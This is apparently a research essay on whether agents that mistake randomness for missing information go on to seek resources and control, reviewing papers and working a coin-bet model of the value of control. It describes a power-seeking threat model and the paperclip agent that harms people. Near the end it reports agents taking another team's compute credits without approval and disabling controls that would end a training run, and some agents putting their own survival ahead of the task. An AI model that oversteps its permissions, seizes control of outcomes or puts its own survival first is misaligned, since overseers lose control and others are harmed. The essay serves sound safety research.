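Models can be trained directly to judge when to stop gathering information. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used simulated conversations in which a doctor questions a patient and another model then attempts a diagnosis. They found points where one answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled the conversation up to there "stop". They replaced that last question with one that left the chance below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". The two versions differ in a single exchange, so a model in training can't succeed by attending to length or tone. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned from the pairs and explanations.

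The trained model led to more correct diagnoses than stopping every conversation after a fixed number of questions equal to the model's average. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said, which is the behaviour Δ detects. It is less clear whether the written explanations helped. They lowered the model's accuracy at sorting conversations into "stop" and "continue" from 85% to 66%. They seemed to improve its internal representations, but that evidence comes from about 30 conversations.

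Every case in the training data had a diagnosis to find. Liu and colleagues also tried extra training that rewarded the model for stopping once the chance of success was at least 50% and for continuing below that. On a question about next week's lottery numbers, the chance of success never reaches 50%, so the model would be rewarded for asking questions indefinitely. Such training could teach an agent to mistake randomness for missing information, unless the data include questions that no further information can settle.

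*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each search a score that combines how new the retrieved text is with how much it helps towards the answer. During training, a controller prompts the agent to stop after several low scores in a row. If the agent tries to stop while searches are still helping and it isn't yet confident of the right answer, the controller prompts it to search once more. The controller intervenes less as training goes on, and the finished agent works without it.

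Averaged over seven sets of questions, the larger of Xiong and colleagues' two agents answered 48% correctly, compared with 39% for a similar agent trained only on whether its final answers were right. A stronger version of the comparison agent reached 43%, so the advantage may be nearer 5 percentage points than 9. In the smaller agent, removing the stop and continue messages lowered accuracy from 41% to 38%. An agent that stops when searches no longer help should also stop searching for future lottery numbers, but the researchers used only questions that have answers.

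The bet from the beginning would be a suitable test. An investigator could offer an agent practice tosses at a price of 1 each, using the 90% or 10% coin in some trials and a coin the agent knows is fair in others. The agent should buy one toss in the first case and none in the second. Before each choice, the investigator would ask the agent how much a toss is worth. An agent that values tosses of the fair coin has mistaken randomness for something more data could reduce. An agent that calls them worthless but buys them anyway is failing to act on its own judgment, as the agents with the broken search tool did.

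## Testing whether chance pushes agents towards control

An agent that pays for useless coin tosses wastes its money but harms nobody else. The safety argument is that a capable agent might not stop there:

1. The agent takes chance for a gap in its knowledge that it can close.
2. It gathers data, and the gap stays open.
3. It decides that it needs more data, and acquires instruments, computing power or money to get it.
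4. When these fail too, it seeks power over the outcome itself, because it can predict an outcome that it sets.

Step 1 sometimes happens. Language models can often recognise chance when asked to look for it, but they don't always look. Step 2 follows from the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, unless the agent finds a new way to measure or compute. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about behaviour and need separate evidence.

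### Does failed data lead to more data?

A thousand evenly split tosses don't help an agent predict the next one, but they should convince it that the coin is fair, and it should then stop tossing. Step 3 therefore holds only for an agent that either never considers chance as an explanation or doesn't act on its own conclusion. The agent that allowed only for a 90% coin and a 10% coin had the first fault.

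Language-model agents sometimes have the second, as the tests with a broken search tool showed. Zhang and colleagues repeated those tests with factual claims to check. After five results they had judged useless, the agents stopped searching and answered on at most 3% of the claims, although a blind guess would have been right half the time. In two further tests, where the failures were harder to recognise, the figure was between 2% and 23%.

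*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested three explanations for a similar habit. Five models searched for the best candidate in a large set using noisy measurements, and three of them measured the same candidates too many times. They might have lost track of their results, not known where to look next, or run out of new candidates worth trying. The researchers tested each explanation by giving the models a matching aid: a table of past results, a note on how the scores worked, or a menu of candidates. The third explanation held up, as the menu reduced repeat measurements. It did so again on a problem built from protein data, where the models' final choices also improved. These models repeated measurements because they lacked new candidates worth trying, which is different from believing that the noise hid something.

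### What control over a coin is worth

Step 4 has a different difficulty, which the bet on a single coin toss shows. The bet pays 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails, so with a coin known to be fair it is worth 1, and information is worth nothing. But if the agent could make the coin always land heads, the bet would be worth 10. The *value of control*, the rise in expected payoff from setting an outcome instead of predicting it, is therefore 9.

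An agent that judges chance perfectly still has a reason to want control, so step 4 doesn't depend on the mistake in step 1. The mistake can even temporarily weaken the agent's motive to seek control.

| What the agent believes about the coin | Expected payoff now | Value of learning the bias | Value of fixing the coin on heads | Value of fixing it after learning the bias (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
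| It is fair | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| It lands heads 90% or 10% of the time, equally likely | 1 | 3.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

An agent that mistakes the fair coin for one of the others expects information to provide some of the benefit that control would. Once it discovers that the coin is fair, it values control at 9, as it would have if it had known from the start. The mistake could still make the agent more dangerous if the instruments and money it acquired during its search also made control easier to gain.

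One of several limits on the motive is that fixing the coin is worthwhile only if the expected loss from doing so, including any penalty, is less than 9. A 10% risk of a penalty of 100 is an expected loss of 10, which is too much.

Bounded payoffs also limit the incentive to tamper with the coins. Each percentage point added to the chance of heads is worth 0.18, so raising the chance from 50% to 90% is worth 7.2, from 90% to 99% another 1.62, and from 99% to 99.9% only 0.16. An agent with one such bet soon has little left to gain, but the incentive grows in proportion to the number of bets, so it is a million times as large for an agent that can place a million of them.

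Some goals don't reward certainty. If the bet paid 1 on either side, control would be worth nothing, although the toss would still have 1 bit of entropy. A forecaster's incentive to control the coin depends on how it is scored. Under log loss, it averages 1 bit per toss on a fair coin and could reduce this to zero by rigging the coin. If its designers instead scored it on how far its loss exceeded the error floor, a forecast of 50% would already get a perfect score, and rigging the coin would gain it nothing.

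### From one coin to power in general

The coin bet supports only the claim that control has value when it takes little effort and the payoff depends on the outcome. *Instrumental convergence* is the wider claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the case for an existential risk needs a strong version of this claim, on which agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal defence nor the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) establish this version.

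*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that many pairs of situations can't be ranked by how much power they give. In one example, an agent may rule out one of n outcomes before a fair lottery chooses among the rest. How much the agent wants this partial control depends on its goal. With ten outcomes, an agent that most wants to avoid one of them can do so completely, while an agent that most wants to get one of them only raises its chance from 10% to 11%. The paper proves that a randomly chosen agent may be almost certain to take this option or almost certain to take an alternative, depending on how its preferences were drawn.

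### The agent that never stops checking

The best-known example of uncertainty driving an agent to acquire resources comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to one of its chapters, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there are ten to stopping. It could therefore keep building equipment to check again, harming people in the process.

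In this example, whether ten paperclips exist is a settled fact, so the agent's doubt is epistemic and better checks would reduce it. The agent therefore isn't mistaking chance for ignorance. The danger comes from its goal, which gives no weight to anything else.

A small penalty for each recount is enough to stop an agent from checking indefinitely. Suppose success is worth 1, the first count leaves a 1% chance of an error, and each independent recount removes 90% of the remaining doubt. The first recount is worth at most 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. With a penalty of 0.0001 per recount, the agent stops after two recounts, but without a penalty it never stops.

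Most replies to Bostrom's example either give checking such a downside or remove its benefit. An agent with several goals has less time for the others whenever it checks on one. If the goal is to have ten paperclips by noon, nothing the agent does after noon can change the result. A goal of having them "as soon as possible" is less safe, because an agent that has finished quickly can still gain by looking for a mistake to correct. If the goal repeats every year, seizing resources to check this year's paperclips could provoke people to resist, which would endanger next year's. After thousands of recounts, that risk would probably exceed the risk of a miscount.

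Another reply is that repeated checks of the same kind quickly become less useful, because an agent that doubts its own memory learns little by consulting it again. But this also gives the agent a reason to build new instruments that don't share the old fault, so the reply partly supports the view it answers.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a condition under which even a free check is worthless. An agent must decide whether to act on a stored memory, which is false with probability p. Acting on a false memory costs θ, and not acting costs κ. A check raises the probability that the memory is false to p⁻ if it contradicts the memory, and lowers it to p⁺ if it confirms it. The check can help only if

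κ/p⁻ < θ < κ/p⁺.

Outside this range, the agent would do the same thing whatever the result of the check. With a 1% chance that the memory is false and a check that is right 90% of the time, p⁻ is 8.3% and p⁺ is 0.11%. The check is then useful only if acting on a false memory is between 12 and 892 times as bad as not acting. For Bostrom's agent, stopping means acting on the memory that the paperclips exist. Carrying on does it no harm, so κ = 0 and stopping is never the better choice, however small p becomes.

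### Policies that copy lucky gambles

Some learned agents handle chance badly when they choose actions, and researchers have traced why. One training method gives a network many recorded runs of a task and has it predict each action from the situation and the *return*, the total reward the run went on to earn. A user then asks the trained network for a high return and lets it act. The Decision Transformer is the best-known system of this kind.

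Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 5 with a probability of 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble is worth

0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4

on average. A record of 1,000 runs of each action contains about 100 runs that earned 5, and all of them are gambles. A network asked for a return of 5 therefore always gambles, and averages −0.4. Asked for a return of 1, it chooses the safe action and gets 1. A record a thousand times longer would contain the same proportions, so more data wouldn't help.

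Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that even a modest request can fail. In their gambling task, one action always pays 1, and one of the two gambles sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. Among recorded runs that earned 1, a third were lucky gambles, so a network that imitates those runs averages

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17.

Their remedy, called ESPER, has three stages. First, one network sorts the runs into groups, while a second predicts each next state from the history and the group label. The first network learns to choose labels that don't improve the second's predictions, so that the labels contain no information about luck. Next, ESPER calculates the average return of each group. Finally, it trains the agent to act on a requested average return instead of a single run's return. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, the groups would have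 averages of 1 and −0.4, so nobody could request a return of 5.

A theorem explains why this works. An agent trained on enough data can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that the goal was reached wouldn't change predictions of how the environment responds to each action. A return of 5 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

The researchers compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the average future reward of each action. The best possible average score was 1 in every task.

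| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes can't block | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues report two scores for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, both below ESPER's. In the game 2048, training it on twenty times as much data (five million frames) didn't improve its performance. CQL, which averages over outcomes, got a perfect score on the gambling task. This shows that the Decision Transformer's failure comes from its training method.

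Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give a starker example, in which a 1% chance of 100 competes with a certain 10. Their method trains the agent on a summary z of how each run went, subject to the conditions

I(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and I(next state; z | history, action) = 0,

where I is mutual information. The summary may include what the agent chose, but nothing about how the environment's random events turned out. A second network estimates the average return for each z, and the agent uses the z with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues argue that ESPER can confuse two quite different behaviours that happen to have the same average return, which z can keep apart.

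In one test, the better of two slot machines paid out 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, but the recorded player had used the better machine only 10% of the time. Wins on the two machines were therefore equally common in the record, and an agent that imitated winning runs chose between the machines at random. It won 50% of the time, while Yang and colleagues' method came close to the best possible 90%. On a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, the methods performed similarly when the recorded player was skilled, but theirs did clearly better when the player was poor. Their method also generally did better than the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random disturbances, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

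These policies act as if their choices had produced the lucky result, which is different from mistaking chance for missing knowledge. Their behavior resembles the illusion of control that Lee and colleagues found in models' reasoning about slot machines. An agent that behaves as if it already controls the outcome has no reason to seek control, so these experiments don't support step 4. They show instead that asking an agent for an exceptional result can make it take bad risks.

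### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A related mistake can make a model's predictions overconfident when it lacks information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

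Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is 50%. In the notation of causal reasoning,

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½,

where "do" means that the model made the choice itself, without the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. They add that asking a model for a high return causes the same problem, because the request acts as false evidence about whatever is hidden.

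If the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, a random choice has an expected value of 0, and looking inside the boxes first would raise it to 1. The deluded model already estimates the value of its choice at 1, so by its own estimate looking would add nothing. It would therefore gather too little information, which is the reverse of step 3.

### Agents that earn rewards for predictability or influence

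Agents can also seek control because their designers reward predictability or influence directly. An agent rewarded for low surprise earns log₂ p for an observation to which it gave probability p, the reverse of the reward that causes the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for *empowerment* earns more when its actions have more influence on what happens next. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines the empowerment of a state s as

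max I(actions; later state | s),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If a lever reliably switches a light on or off, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lever fails to do what the agent wants 10% of the time, it has 0.53 bits, and if the light is random it has none.

These rewards give different reasons to interfere with a fair coin. The table shows what an agent would earn per toss.

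| Situation | Reward for surprise | Reward for low surprise | Empowerment | Payoff from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent watches the coin | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent looks away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The coin is stuck on heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The agent can set the coin, and always chooses heads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

An agent that minimizes surprise can do equally well by looking away from a random coin or by making it always land the same way. A coin stuck on heads is no better than a random one for an agent that maximizes empowerment, because the agent can't influence either.

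*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested the reward for low surprise in games where unexpected events happen whatever the agent does. Without any reward for playing well, the agent learned to clear rows in Tetris almost perfectly, because new patterns kept appearing as the board filled. In the shooting game Doom it learned to dodge fireballs. As a simulated humanoid it learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while agents that sought novelty jumped off.

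Keeping surprise low can require planning. In a haunted house with pursuing enemies, the agent accepted more surprise early on while it searched for the doors to a safe room, but had much less later. It needed an extra reward for exploration to discover this strategy. Berseth and colleagues expected the method to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the agent acts.

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest test of the link between gathering data and seeking control. In one of its environments, the agent sees only a small area around itself. One of the two rooms is empty, and the other contains particles that keep moving until the agent tags them. The researchers trained agents with the same abilities but different rewards.

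| What the agent earned rewards for | What it did about the moving particles |
|---|---|
| Information about where things are | Found and watched them, but didn't stop them |
| Images that it found unsurprising | Often hid in the empty room |
| Stable beliefs about the whole environment | Found them and stopped them |
| Empowerment | Watched them slightly more than a randomly acting agent, but didn't control them |

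The third reward is the negative of the divergence between the agent's current belief and the average of its beliefs so far. A particle that moves out of sight makes the belief less certain, so the agent does better by stopping the particle than by hiding from it. In a Doom arena, the agent with this reward turned around and shot the monsters. The agent rewarded for information kept watching a nearby monster's unpredictable movements.

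The information-seeking agent was therefore in the position that step 3 describes, collecting data about movements it couldn't fully predict. It could have removed the uncertainty by tagging a particle or shooting a monster, but it didn't learn to do so. Agents learned to take control when the reward favoured stability. This is evidence against a general tendency to move from collecting data to taking control, though it comes from small games and agents with a single built-in reward. An agent that reasons about how to reach a long-term goal could behave differently.

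Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for stability might trap or destroy living things to make them predictable, and that several robots with this reward might disable one another. In a milder version that already involves people, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds a reward for low surprise to an agent that influences people's energy use. The agent earns more of this reward when it gets people to change their energy use less from day to day, which is what its designers want.

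In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) had two policies take turns controlling one agent. The first was rewarded for putting the second into surprising situations, and the second was rewarded for avoiding surprise. In a small world with dark rooms and rooms full of flashing lights, the second policy first learned to retreat to a dark room. The first then learned to return to the lights, and the second learned to lock the door so that the first couldn't reach them. An agent trained only for low surprise stayed in dark rooms or turned to face the wall. Controlling the randomness became worthwhile only when an opponent kept bringing it back.

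Studies of empowerment provide less evidence about chance. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), agents in a world of blocks reshaped their surroundings and dealt with hazards to survive, but the world was deterministic. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues used empowerment successfully on several standard control problems, with only small random disturbances. In principle, an agent that seeks empowerment should avoid noise or remove it, because it has more influence when its actions have reliable effects. Neither study tests which of the two it would do when chance has a large effect.

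### Tests on language-model agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language-model agents seek control because they mistake chance for ignorance. A test of this would need to vary the source of the uncertainty while keeping the payoffs the same. Several studies measure part of what such a test would require.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much an agent's actions affect later states. An agent can have a lot of influence because it is good at its task, without wanting influence for its own sake. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses another model to score written answers for signs of six behaviours, including evading shutdown and self-copying. None of the six concerns chance, and the paper notes that such answers don't establish that a model has a corresponding goal.

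*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world with limited energy and told them to fetch treasure. When the route crossed a lethal poison zone, some models put survival ahead of the task. Because the danger was part of the route, this shows how agents respond to a threat rather than to randomness.

Even a correct response to chance can look like power-seeking. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, defines power-seeking to include actions aimed at getting more resources than an agent needs for short-term survival. An agent that stores food because harvests are random would fit this definition, although it has understood the risk correctly and may not want to control anyone. A test of step 4 would have to distinguish storing reserves from trying to control the source of the randomness.

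The most careful of these tests, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), measures how often agents take a forbidden shortcut when it would help them. It gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. An agent could, for example, take cloud-computing credits from another team without approval or disable the controls that were about to end a training run. The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases.

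The tasks came in eight versions, which differed in monitoring, the stakes and whether the official procedure worked, among other things. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the coin bet, where control is worth most when nothing else can improve the result. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't vary whether success depended on chance or on something the agent could find out, so their results can't show whether either kind of uncertainty makes agents more likely to take control.
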